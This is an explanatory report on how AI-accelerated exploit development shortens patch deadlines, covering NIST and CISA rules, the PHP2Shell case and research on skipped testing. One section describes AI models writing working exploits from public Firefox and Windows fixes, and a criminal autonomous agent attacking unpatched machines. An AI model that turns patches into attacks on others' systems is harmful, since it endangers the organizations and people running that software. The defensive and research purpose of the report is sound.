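# Security patching under AI-shortened deadlines: skipped tests, outages and how patching agents should verify fixes

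## What happens between finding a flaw and installing its fix?

A security patch is a change to installed software that removes a flaw an attacker could use. Browsers, phones and the servers behind banks and hospitals all receive patches, many of them monthly or weekly. The software maker writes and releases each patch, and then every organization that runs the software has to install it. For years, organizations could take weeks to do this without much harm, because skilled people also needed weeks to turn a patch into an attack. AI systems now do much of that work in hours, and governments and companies have responded by shortening their patching deadlines. The worry is that teams will meet these deadlines by skipping the tests that show whether a patch breaks anything, and that faulty patches will then cause outages.

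Suppose a small payment company runs a service that accepts card payments from web shops. Much of the service is other people's code, including a free, open-source library that reads incoming web requests and turns each web address into the name of a file on the server. The library should only hand out files from one public folder, but its check misses dots and slashes written in encoded form (`%2e%2e%2f` instead of `../`). Anyone who sends an address encoded this way can get files from outside the folder, including the one that holds the company's bank credentials. Engineers call this a path traversal flaw. An exploit is a procedure or piece of code that uses the flaw to attack the system.

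### The maker's half: report, fix, release

A well-meaning finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, and both keep quiet while the maker works on a fix. Anthropic, the AI company, said in May 2026 that finders usually publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after the patch if the maker is quicker. Project Zero, Google's flaw-hunting team, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the patch. In July 2025 its head, Willis (2025), added a trial rule under which the team announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw, naming the product and the dates. The 90-day deadline puts pressure on makers who would otherwise neglect a report. Most makers meet it; in an earlier count, Google Project Zero (2019) found that 60 of 1,927 flaws had gone public without a patch.

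Next the maintainer of the library reproduces the flaw and changes the code so that the library decodes an address before checking it. The maintainer then runs the known exploit against both versions to confirm that it works on the old one and fails on the new one. The maintainer also runs regression tests, which check whether the change broke anything that worked before.

Researchers call a patch plausible if it stops the known exploit and passes the available tests but has not been shown to be correct. Such a patch can still be wrong. For example, a new check might block `%2e%2e%2f` but not the same characters encoded twice, so an attacker could get past it by adding another layer of encoding.

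A small fix may take an afternoon to write, but getting to it can take much longer, especially now that AI systems produce reports faster than volunteers can handle them. Anthropic's public dashboard, quoted in a post at Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 open-source projects by May 22, 2026, and Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of them.

A finished fix can also wait to be released. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) looked at 18 Firefox security fixes and found a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public source code and its release to users. That is fast by industry standards, and Mozilla has since moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Microsoft ships most Windows fixes on the second Tuesday of each month and makes exceptions for the most urgent.

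When the flaw is in a library, people who use the payment service face another wait, because they cannot install the library's new version themselves and the company has to rebuild its service with it. Willis, whom CyberScoop quoted, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the time when a library's maker has a fix but the products that depend on the library have not shipped it.

### The installing organization's half

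The maintainer tested the library in isolation, without knowing that the payment company exists or that one of its largest shops sends invoice numbers containing an encoded slash, such as `INV%2F2231`. The old version accepted these numbers, but the new one decodes the slash, treats the number as a suspicious path and rejects the request. Every payment from that shop now fails, even though the library works as its maintainer intended. Only the company's own tests can catch this, and a short deadline makes the company more likely to skip them.

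*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by NIST, the US standards body, starts with identifying which machines have the flaw. This requires an inventory of software down to individual packages and libraries. With a current inventory, the search takes minutes and includes servers that people would otherwise forget to patch. Without one, people have to check each machine. The guide rejects the older practice of updating the inventory through monthly or quarterly scans. It also recommends recording how much each machine matters, so that teams patch the payment server before a spare laptop.

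The company then downloads the patch and checks that no attacker has swapped or altered it on the way, which software can do in seconds. Next, the company tests the patch on a copy of the service. An automated suite may finish within the hour, but a manual trial with a partner bank can take days. If the suite includes a payment from the shop with the slashes, the company finds the regression here. Otherwise, the patch goes on to approval with the regression undetected.

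Approval means that someone other than the installer confirms that the tests ran, that no other work conflicts with the change and that the change can be undone. The decision is quick, but the wait before installation can be long. Souppaya and Scarfone give the example of a machine that its owners may only restart during a monthly maintenance outage. Most organizations therefore also have a category for emergency changes, which may skip some of the normal testing, approval or waiting.

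A company should install the patch in a staged rollout, putting it on growing shares of its machines and checking for trouble between steps. The small first group, which it watches most closely, is called the canary. Faults that appear only under real traffic, such as the failing invoices, can then be caught while they affect a few percent of payments instead of all of them. For large routine rollouts, Souppaya and Scarfone suggest a first round of a few days with technically skilled users and a second of a few weeks with volunteers from across the organization. For emergencies, they suggest shortening the canary period to between a few minutes and a few hours, then patching the remaining machines over hours or days. They keep the canary even in a crisis, writing that it may help to confirm on a few machines that the patch "is not corrupted and does not break the software".

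After installation, somebody has to verify that the patch has taken effect, since some patches do nothing until the machine restarts. Monitoring then continues for as long as the patch matters, to catch changes in how the software behaves and machines that have lost the patch without anyone noticing, for instance because an administrator restored an old backup. Diamond, Kerman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Enterprise Patching for General IT Systems*, NIST's companion guide, add that an attacker may remove a patch to get back in.

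If payments fail, the company can roll back the change, returning the system to its previous state. This may take minutes if the rollback was prepared. Rolling back a security patch also restores the flaw, so the team needs some other protection straight away. An organization's change failure rate is the share of its changes that are rolled back, cause an incident or need an urgent repair.

All of this takes a typical organization weeks. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches put the median time to patch at 43 days, up from 32, according to the security site Steelwise.

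### Why a published patch helps attackers

During those weeks the patch is public, and attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, a technique known as patch diffing. In the example, the comparison shows that one line moved, so that the library now decodes addresses before it checks them. An attacker who knows web software will conclude that the old version let encoded addresses through, and will try some on every payment service that has not updated. Attackers without the source code can compare the compiled programs instead, though this takes more work.

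Turning a patch into an exploit used to be slow, specialized work. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch that would have stopped it. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much AI has changed that. They gave the company's model Claude Mythos Preview the public code changes for the 18 Firefox flaws, plus versions of the browser's JavaScript engine from before and after each fix, and no internet access. The model wrote working exploits for 8 of the flaws, the first in just under an hour. Had it started when Mozilla published the fix for that flaw, the exploit would have been ready 18 days before the patched Firefox came out. For 21 Windows flaws, where the model had only compiled programs to compare, it built 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers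 with an exploit still have to find targets and avoid detection. The Firefox tests also ran on the JavaScript engine alone, without the protections of the full browser.

A later experiment attacked the full browser with a model anyone can download. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, against six Firefox releases and broke all six, for about $1,000 each and in as little as 12 hours. For the most recent versions, the model needed a second, unpublished flaw as well as the public fixes. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser after roughly $100,000 of computing, so the danger varies a good deal with the target.

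Something close to the payment example has happened outside the laboratory. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains the web library cohttp, put a fix for a path traversal flaw online for review. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that about ten minutes later Madhavapeddy's own web server logged requests with encoded traversal sequences, the pattern the fix addressed. Before publishing anything, he had given an AI agent the code and a rough hint about where to look, and it produced a working exploit in under a minute. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, argues that attackers no longer need the patch because a rumor of the flaw is enough.

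A flaw's time to exploit is the time from its public disclosure to its first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came before the disclosure.

### Two risks that pull against each other

If the payment company waits, somebody may steal the bank credentials, but if it installs the fix at once, it may cut off its own customers. Souppaya and Scarfone write that faster installation gives attackers less time but raises the risk of disruption, because there is less testing. More testing lowers that risk but gives attackers more time. Testing also takes staff time and can still miss problems. NIST made nearly the same point in August 2025, when it expanded its catalog of security controls to include a review of why an update failed.

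Diamond and colleagues at NIST hedge on whether patching causes outages. Their abstract states that "the act of patching can reduce system and service availability", but a few pages later patching is only "perceived" to do so. Souppaya and Scarfone, also at NIST, accept that patches cause disruptions but still argue for patching, because an organization can largely control those disruptions, unlike the ones from a break-in. This argument is sensible for a company that uses canaries and can roll back, but much weaker for one that sends an untested patch to every machine at once, because that company has given up the control the argument depends on. Which risk is greater in a given case depends on how likely each disruption is and how much damage it would do.

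They recommend deciding in advance which procedure applies. Routine patching covers everything on a normal release cycle. It is the kind organizations most often postpone, but a later emergency patch may require installing all the skipped patches first. Emergency patching is for severe flaws and for flaws already under attack, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists in its public Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. A patch deadline is the time a rule or policy allows for dealing with a flaw. In June 2026, CISA replaced its fixed two-week deadline for new KEV entries with a risk score, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported, so the two weeks that Souppaya and Scarfone cite are out of date.

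Mitigation blocks the attack and leaves the flaw in place. The payment company could add a firewall rule that rejects any address with encoded dots and slashes, or take the service offline. Such a rule can be live within minutes and gives the company time to test the patch. But a carelessly written rule would also reject `INV%2F2231`, so the mitigation needs a quick test too. Souppaya and Scarfone want every emergency mitigation to have a scheduled date for installing the patch and removing the workaround.

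### Which steps AI systems now perform

AI is most advanced at finding flaws and exploiting them, the two stages where only code matters. About 50 organizations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to Anthropic's models, have found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to SecurityWeek. Google's researchers also found an exposed criminal server running a system named exploit_agent. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the system reads new software updates, works out what they fix, writes an attack and tries it on machines that have not updated, without a person directing each step. Google did not disclose how many victims the system had.

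AI systems also write patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux operating system, was skeptical at first but now calls some of them "pretty good", according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Google includes an automated patching tool, CodeMender, in the defense product it sells to companies, Mancini (2026) reported in The Hill. AI could also do part of the testing. In the Windows experiment, an AI grader rebuilt each exploit, ran it on a fresh machine and looked for cheating, which is much like checking whether a patch stops an attack.

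Some software has long installed patches automatically, without AI. Firefox downloads its own updates, and Microsoft's Autopatch service gets a Windows patch to 90% of a company's enrolled devices in about seven days and forces a restart on day 11. Patching agents are new. These AI systems write, test or install patches with little or no human involvement in each step. They need a verification cadence, meaning a fixed order, timing and duration for the checks a patch must pass before and during installation.

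So far, mostly the software makers have sped up. In ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*, Daniel Bechenea, a security manager at the testing firm Pentest-Tools, says that makers who use AI will ship more patches, faster, but that this does nothing to help the organizations that receive them install them any quicker.

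## How far has AI shortened patch deadlines?

Organizations already have far more patches to install than they did a year ago. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to a count by the security firm Qualys reported in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. In the same story, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, puts the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 at 100,000.

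Bressers counts CVEs, the numbered public entries for newly disclosed flaws, across all software and whether or not a patch exists, while Qualys counts the flaws that one company fixed in one month. Microsoft bundles its Windows fixes into one cumulative update, so neither figure is a number of patches. An administrator may install hundreds of fixes at once. That saves work, but if one fix breaks something, the administrator usually has to remove the whole bundle.

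Bressers also finds that 1,363 of the disclosed flaws, or about 1.4%, are known to have been used in attacks. The true share is probably higher, because some attacks go unnoticed and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

### How quickly do attackers arrive?

A flaw's time to exploit is the time between its disclosure and the first known attack, but both dates are less certain than they look. A flaw may become public through a CVE entry, an announcement, a patch or a leak, and these can be days apart. The date of the first known attack depends on who was monitoring for attacks and whether the researcher counts failed attempts.

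Petrunov (2026), in *CISA BOD 26-04*, reports that attackers used 28.3% of flaws with publicly available exploits within 24 hours of disclosure. The figure comes from Petrunov's employer, Action1, which sells automatic patching and uses the figure to argue that three days is too slow. It covers only flaws with public exploits, so it can't be applied to all flaws.

Average times to exploit are even more misleading, because they cover only exploited flaws and leave out the other 98,600 or so in Bressers's count. If the average were one day, the payment company would know how soon attacks begin on the flaws attackers choose, but not how likely attackers are to choose the one in its web library. As a rough estimate, if the 28.3% applied to all 1,363 exploited flaws, attackers would have used about 386 of the 100,000 flaws within a day of disclosure. This is a small share, but it is still more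 than one flaw a day, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

A few extreme cases can also distort the average. Suppose five flaws have times to exploit of −200, 0, 1, 5 and 30 days. The mean is about −33 days, which suggests that attacks usually start about a month before disclosure, although only one of the five started before it. The median is one day after disclosure.

The average time to exploit for recent flaws comes out short even if attackers have not sped up, because the slower attacks have not happened yet. By early December 2026, for example, a flaw disclosed in October can have a time to exploit of at most about two months. A fairer method is to take all the flaws disclosed in a given period, exploited or not, and measure the share that attackers had used after a day, a week and a month. Comparing those shares across years would show whether the first few days have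 become more dangerous.

The best evidence that AI has shortened patch deadlines is still Anthropic's Firefox experiment and the probes of Madhavapeddy's server. These cases show what attackers can now do, but not how often they do it.

### PHP2Shell, October 2026

A deadline that starts when a patch is released doesn't help if attacks begin before then. This happened in October 2026 with PHP, the programming language behind WordPress, Drupal and much of the rest of the web. Two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The details and the fix were supposed to come out together in a coordinated disclosure, but the details leaked first, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*.

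- October 17: The first known attempts take place, as Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) credits Amazon with recording an attempt four days before the patches.
- October 20, 21:57 UTC: A request that looks like an exploit reaches a honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks. The security company that runs it describes the request in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and puts it about 16 hours before the patch.
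- October 21: With the details already leaked, the PHP project releases fixed versions of PHP 8.2, 8.3, 8.4 and 8.5. Mass attack activity begins shortly afterwards.
- October 27: CISA gives US federal agencies until Thursday, October 29, to deal with the flaws, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

Amazon's records show exploitation starting four days before the patch, and OffSeq's show it starting 16 hours before, so the time to exploit is negative in both. OffSeq first saw a second type of attack at 16:21 UTC on October 21, a couple of hours after the patch. Counting only that type would make the time to exploit positive.

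Until the patch was released on October 21, only a mitigation could have protected anyone, so a patch deadline would not have helped. Speed mattered after the release, but CISA's deadline fell eight days after it and twelve days after the first known attempt.

On the day of the release, Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) noted that the available reports did not establish how widely these attacks had succeeded, and this was still unclear when DiMolfetta wrote six days later. OffSeq's decoys, which can record attempts but cannot be broken into this way, received attempts from nine addresses in the first 48 hours.

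Problems other than testing also slowed the defenders down. According to InfoQ, administrators were busy that day with basic questions, such as whether their systems used PHP at all, who supplied a fixed version and whether the update had worked. Many servers also ran outdated versions. The flaws go back to PHP 5.4, and OffSeq lists only source-code backports for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, which somebody has to compile. An up-to-date inventory would have helped these operators more than skipping a regression test, which would have saved them little time.

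### The US directive of June 2026

In June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (*BOD 26-04*), which sets patch deadlines for civilian federal agencies. The agency gave AI as one of its reasons, warning in the directive that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" once a patch is out. Smith (2026) writes in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that officials had reportedly discussed a three-day deadline in May, and that the talks intensified after reports about Claude Mythos Preview.

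CISA shortened the deadlines partly because of AI and partly because organizations were still leaving many known flaws unfixed, which is an older problem. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) takes these figures, originally Verizon's, from a CISA blog post.

The deadline for each flaw on each machine depends on four questions:

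1. Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network?
2. Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Does the attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE, and the agency has to answer the first itself. Petrunov lists all 16 possible combinations of answers, which fit into a small table. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that somebody has already broken in.

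| Flaw | Public machine, total control | Public machine, partial control | Internal machine, total control | Internal machine, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, automatable | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check | 14 days |
| In KEV, not automatable | 3 days + check | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not in KEV, automatable | 3 days | 14 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, not automatable | 14 days | 60 days | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |

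AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* quotes a simpler rule that Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, gave reporters. Agencies have three days to patch when three or more of the four risk factors apply. This matches Petrunov's table. Tenable's summary differs slightly, giving three days for every KEV flaw that allows total control. The table gives 14 days for such a flaw if the machine is internal and the attack cannot be automated.

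If the payment company were a federal agency, its path traversal flaw would fall in the three-day tier even if no one had attacked it yet. The service is public, an attacker can automate the request, and the exposed file holds the bank credentials. CISA counts exploits that reliably reveal login credentials as giving total control.

The deadlines count calendar days, so the fix for a flaw added to the KEV catalog on a Friday is due by Monday. The clock starts when CISA adds the flaw to KEV or when the agency finds it on a machine and updates its reporting dashboard, whichever comes first. Public disclosure does not start the clock, so the PHP deadline could fall long after the patch.

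### Which deadlines became longer?

BOD 26-04 replaced two earlier directives. Under BOD 22-01, from 2021, agencies generally had two weeks to fix new KEV flaws and six months to fix older ones. Under BOD 19-02, from 2019, they had 15 days to fix flaws in internet-facing systems rated critical on a standard severity scale, and 30 days to fix those rated high.

CISA presents the new scheme as a relief as well as a burden. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told agencies to concentrate on the highest risks and defer the rest. In an early analysis, only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. According to Tenable, these figures come from one large agency, though AFCEA presents them as figures for federal agencies in general. They also count each flaw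 once for every machine it affects, so at 1%, an agency with a million such instances would still have 10,000 to fix within three days.

The relief is smaller than those percentages suggest. No new KEV flaw got a longer deadline. Of the eight KEV combinations in the table, four went from about two weeks to three days and four stayed at 14 days. Petrunov lists the option to defer low-risk cases as a change for KEV flaws, but the only two combinations that can wait for an upgrade are for flaws outside the catalog.

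For other flaws on public machines, some deadlines shortened and others lengthened. The deadline for a critical flaw that an attacker can automate to gain total control fell from 15 days to three. Agencies now have 60 days instead of 30 to fix a high-severity flaw that allows only partial control and can't be automated. On internal machines, the old directives set no deadline for flaws outside KEV, so the new deadline of 60 days or the next upgrade is formally an added requirement. It still saves work for an agency whose own policy was to patch everything within a month, and that agency could use the saved time to test urgent patches.

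### What counts as meeting the deadline?

The directive is legally binding on civilian federal agencies but does not cover exempted military and intelligence systems. Contractors must follow it only if their contracts require it, and other private companies do not have to. The full set of deadlines becomes mandatory on December 7, 2026, after the November outages, although CISA was already setting dates for individual KEV flaws, as it did with PHP. The consequences of missing a deadline are mostly administrative. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that BOD 22-01 did not penalize late agencies, and the new text lists no penalties either.

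Agencies have some alternatives to patching. The directive, reposted in Red Sky Alliance's *prioritizing security updates based on risk*, defines remediation as eliminating the flaw "through patching, decommissioning the system, or another action". A firewall rule leaves the flaw in place, so it is not remediation by this definition. But for the combinations that require a check for intruders, CISA accepts "remediation or mitigation" within three days. Read literally, this makes the rule more flexible for the worst flaws than for some milder ones. Petrunov, however, takes mitigation to be enough for every three-day case.

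An agency can also take a machine off the internet, which moves it from a public column of the table to an internal one. For an automatable flaw that gives total control, this extends the deadline from three days to 60 if the flaw is outside KEV, but inside KEV the internal deadline is also three days. Taking a payment service offline to avoid a risky patch also causes an outage.

The directive gives no guidance on whether agencies should test a patch before installing it. Its only connection to testing is a footnote that takes a definition from the NIST guide by Souppaya and Scarfone, which recommends keeping a canary deployment even in emergencies.

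For flaws that require a check for intruders, the binding deadline is three days, but CISA's separate implementation guidance recommends a tighter schedule. According to a summary on Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, an agency should work out what is affected within two hours of the KEV listing, then save evidence and apply critical patches between hours 2 and 24. It should analyze the evidence on the second day and write a report on the third. Whoever patches has to collect the evidence first, because a restart can erase it. The summary doesn't include a step for testing the patch.

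*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that CISA treats the available patch as the default remedy but tells agencies to contact it about special cases that cause "severe difficulty". A patch that fails its regression tests would seem to qualify. The law firm still calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic", and worries that companies will mistake them for a schedule everyone should follow.

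### Cloud providers, India and the United Kingdom

Cloud companies that sell to the US government can lose business if they miss the deadlines, because they need a certification from FedRAMP, the government's cloud security program. Days after the directive came out, FedRAMP (2026) moved its own new rules on handling flaws forward from June 1, 2027, to December 7, 2026. Providers that are not ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

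FedRAMP's rules are stricter than CISA's in one way, because providers must assume that an attacker can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. If a provider applied that assumption to CISA's table, the deadline for patching a KEV flaw that gives partial control of a public machine would drop from 14 days to three.

FedRAMP's time limits are also more flexible. A provider must fix KEV flaws on CISA's schedule "unless there are valid technical reasons not to do so". A flaw also does not need a full fix if the provider mitigates it until attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet. FedRAMP's notice contains no instruction to test patches, but a failed test looks like a valid technical reason for delay. However, FedRAMP describes all its time limits as maximums and tells providers to be much faster.

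The shortest patch deadline in the blueprint from India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, is 12 hours, "where feasible", followed by longer tiers. An organization that needs a day to test whether a patch breaks its service therefore has grounds to argue that 12 hours was not feasible. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the same pressure in May 2026 with guidance on a "patch wave", a surge of fixes for organizations to install. Guidance of this kind does not carry the legal force of a CISA directive.

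### Do the rules force teams to skip tests?

A three-day patch deadline leaves time for a good deal of testing. A payment company, for example, could put a firewall rule in place within minutes, after checking that ordinary invoices still get through. It could run its automated tests in the next hour or two, watch a canary deployment for four hours during a busy period, and install the patch on the remaining machines over the following day. All of this would take well under 72 hours. NIST's emergency schedule can also fit within that time.

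The company would not have time to run a four-day trial with its partner bank, hold the patch for the monthly maintenance window or spend weeks testing with volunteer users. Action1's patching software waits seven days by default between one group of machines and the next. Petrunov points out that customers can cut this to hours or even minutes and the same checks still run, but problems have less time to appear. A fault in the web library that breaks every invoice would probably show up within an hour, but one that slowly fills the server's memory or affects only the month-end accounts might take longer.

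The 12-hour and 24-hour targets are harder to meet. A team can run an automated test suite and a short canary in that time, but only if it has prepared both in advance and somebody is available at night. If the tests find a regression, there may be no time to fix it and test again, so the team needs a mitigation that it can leave in place.

Few organizations patch this quickly today. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) describes the federal deadlines as shorter than those of most mature companies. Smith reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to lead CISA's response to software flaws, has warned that overly aggressive timelines can overwhelm IT teams and make them worse at deciding what to fix first. But Butera told reporters that CISA chose a three-day deadline over a 24-hour one because it believed agencies could meet it.

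The pressure to skip tests comes more from what agencies have to report. They must send CISA the status of their KEV flaws, automatically or every two weeks, so CISA can see when a patch is late. The directive does not require them to report whether they tested the patch. A manager short of time on the third day can therefore skip the regression tests and, at least until something breaks, still have a perfect compliance record.

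## Do short deadlines make teams skip tests?

Testing is the easiest step to give up. It comes late, so it loses whatever time the earlier steps overran. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) examines an Australian state health agency that patched on a four-week timetable. Staff had two days to fetch a new patch, until the end of the first week to assess it, the end of the second to test it and the end of the fourth to install it. If they finished the assessment on day ten instead of day seven, testers would have four days left instead of seven.

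Skipping a test also usually causes no trouble. If one patch in 50 breaks something, a team that installs ten patches untested has about an 82% chance of seeing no problems, and may well decide that testing is a waste of time. A team that tests all ten will usually see them all pass, and could draw the same conclusion. In *Not as easy as just update* (2024), a survey of 220 system administrators, 24% said the main reason for their testing setup was that patches rarely cause errors.

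A late patch, on the other hand, shows up in the reports that federal agencies send to CISA, while a skipped test does not.

### How a test queue fills up

A team can run out of time to test when more patches arrive, even if every deadline stays the same. Suppose the payment company has one test environment, and fully testing a patch, including trial payments with the partner bank, takes four hours of staff time. The company can test 10 patches in a 40-hour week. Normally 6 arrive, which leaves 16 hours for retests and sick days.

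Now the number rises tenfold, to 60 a week. Twelve patches arrive each working day and the company tests two, so the queue grows by 10 a day. After two days, a new patch joins 20 others and has to wait two weeks for its turn. If the company has a 14-day deadline, it will miss it for every patch that arrives from then on, unless it changes how it tests. It has several options for each week's 60 patches:

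- Test 10 fully and let the other 50 wait, which means missing deadlines.
- Test the 10 riskiest and install the other 50 untested.
- Test all 60 for 40 minutes each instead of four hours.
- Test them in 10 bundles of six. Every patch then gets a full test, but when a bundle fails, somebody has to find out which patch was responsible.

Only the first option gives every installed patch a full test of its own, but it also is the only one that shows up as a compliance failure. Hiring a third more testers would raise capacity only to about 13 patches a week. If software could run the whole test unattended in an hour, day and night, the same environment could handle 168 patches a week.

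A tenfold rise is an assumption. Since Microsoft bundles its fixes, an administrator may still have only one Windows update to test. But that update now contains far more changes that could break something, so a test that used to be thorough enough may no longer be.

### What research on time pressure has found

The best overview of the research is *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), which covers 102 papers selected from 5,414 sources. Among the papers that measured outcomes, using company data or experiments, nine found lower quality under time pressure and three found higher quality. In two of those three, the difference was so small that chance could easily explain it, and the third relied on a simple correlation. Most of the papers also found that people worked faster, at least under low to moderate pressure.

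The count is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because the review classifies results by their direction, even when they are weak. One study that points toward lower quality has a p-value of 0.4, so a difference at least that large would appear about 40% of the time if pressure had no effect. Kuutila and colleagues also suspect that quality falls simply because people spend less time on the work, which would still be a problem for patching.

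Mäntylä and Itkonen gave people different amounts of time to test software by hand. Those with less time found fewer defects in total but more per hour. They calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find about as many defects as unhurried ones with 59% less effort, though someone would have to remove the duplicate reports. A company with one day to test a patch might therefore do better to have five people test it for an hour each than one person for five hours.

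A second experiment, by Mäntylä and other colleagues, rewarded participants for finishing early instead of cutting them off. Participants reviewed requirements and wrote test cases more efficiently, and the quality of the test cases hardly changed. Time pressure did more harm in an experiment by Topi and colleagues, where participants writing database queries got no faster and produced fewer correct queries. The researchers attributed this to people having no good way to speed up this kind of work. Many regression tests can't be hurried either. If a test suite needs four hours of computer time, a team that wants to finish sooner can only add computers or run fewer tests.

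These experiments measured how well people work when they have less time, but not whether they skip checks. The evidence on skipped checks comes mostly from interviews and surveys. Developers interviewed by Rahmandad and Weiss said they worked harder under pressure, then started to omit code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of a program separately) and documentation. Cao and colleagues heard much the same about unit tests in their interviews. In a survey of 226 people, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing software, more than named any other obstacle.

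Verner and colleagues studied eight failed projects and found that overly aggressive delivery dates had led teams to omit quality checks in six of them. Their sample excluded projects that skipped the same checks and did well. Hale and colleagues found no increase in defects on rushed projects at a company with well-documented procedures. Formal procedures may have made checks harder to drop, but the result could also be chance.

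Almost all of this research is about writing software, which is different work from installing somebody else's patch. The review excluded studies of tasks other than software development. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017), an earlier review by the same group, still listed "teams run fewer tests under time pressure" as a hypothesis for others to test. The interviews make this seem likely, but the size of the effect on patching is unknown.

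### Where do patches get stuck?

If testing caused most patching delays, a team with a short deadline would have a strong reason to skip it. Dissanayake and colleagues have the most detailed data on what causes these delays. They studied a health agency that had outsourced the patching of 1,500 servers to an American company. The two organizations tracked their joint tasks in a spreadsheet. The researchers analyzed the entries from October 2016 to May 2021 and sat in on 66 meetings. Of 232 completed tasks, 132 were late.

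Of the 132 late tasks, 54% were late during installation, 15% during testing and 15% during the check after installation. Dropping testing entirely would therefore have directly sped up only about 20 of them.

The researchers also recorded why each task was late, and most were late for several reasons. Poor coordination was the most common, at 24.9% of the 417 reasons, followed by people not supplying information on time, at 16.8%. Teams waited for hospitals to agree to a restart, missed emails or did not know whom to ask. These percentages overlap with the ones for testing and installation, because a test can be late for lack of coordination, so the 25% for coordination can't be added to the 15% for testing.

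Testing delays were less common than installation delays, but they lasted longer. They averaged 3.6 months, the same as delays in assessing patches and longer than delays at any other stage. That average includes time spent on work other than running tests. One task that the researchers classed as testing was planned to take one week but took a year, because many patches would not install until somebody had updated the underlying products. The teams would have needed those updates even if they had skipped testing.

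Skipping tests can also cause delays later. An employee of the patching company told the researchers that some systems had no test environment, so staff tested patches on live systems, and the failures delayed the work. At one meeting, the two organizations argued because printers had stopped working after a patch and the patching company had not checked them properly.

Two organizations in one country's health sector are a small sample, and their normal deadline was a month, although they aimed to install the most critical patches within 48 hours. But other companies seem to have similar problems. Adaptiva's *The State of Patch Management* (2025) reports that 64% of survey respondents said their biggest obstacle was coordinating the detection of flaws with fixing them, and more than 75% said both IT and security must approve a patch. Adaptiva sells software that automates patching, so it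 has an interest in this result.

A company facing a three-day deadline could therefore save more time by arranging approvals in advance than by cutting its tests. The Australian teams met every two weeks, so a question held for the next meeting could miss a three-day deadline by more than a week. But skipping a test is easier, because an engineer can do it immediately without asking anyone, while reorganizing approvals takes months and involves several departments.

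### Drift and the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off

Safety researchers have described this kind of behavior in other industries. Jens Rasmussen's 1997 paper *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* describes work as bounded by three limits, which are bankruptcy, a workload staff can't bear, and the limit of safe practice. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move the work toward the limit of safe practice. Nobody knows exactly where that limit is until there is an accident. Each step looks sensible when people take it, and it becomes the new normal if nothing goes wrong.

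At the payment company, drift might begin when the team installs one urgent patch without the partner-bank trial. Nothing breaks, so the team drops the trial for all urgent patches. As more patches count as urgent, the trial gradually disappears without anyone deciding to abolish it.

In the 2009 book *The ETTO Principle* (efficiency-thoroughness trade-off), Erik Hollnagel, another Danish safety researcher, made the related argument that people constantly trade thoroughness for efficiency and can rarely maximize both. They usually do so by making small, reasonable assumptions, such as that something is normally fine or that somebody else has already checked it. The payment company makes the second assumption when it relies on the maintainer's tests of the web library, which do not include `INV%2F2231`.

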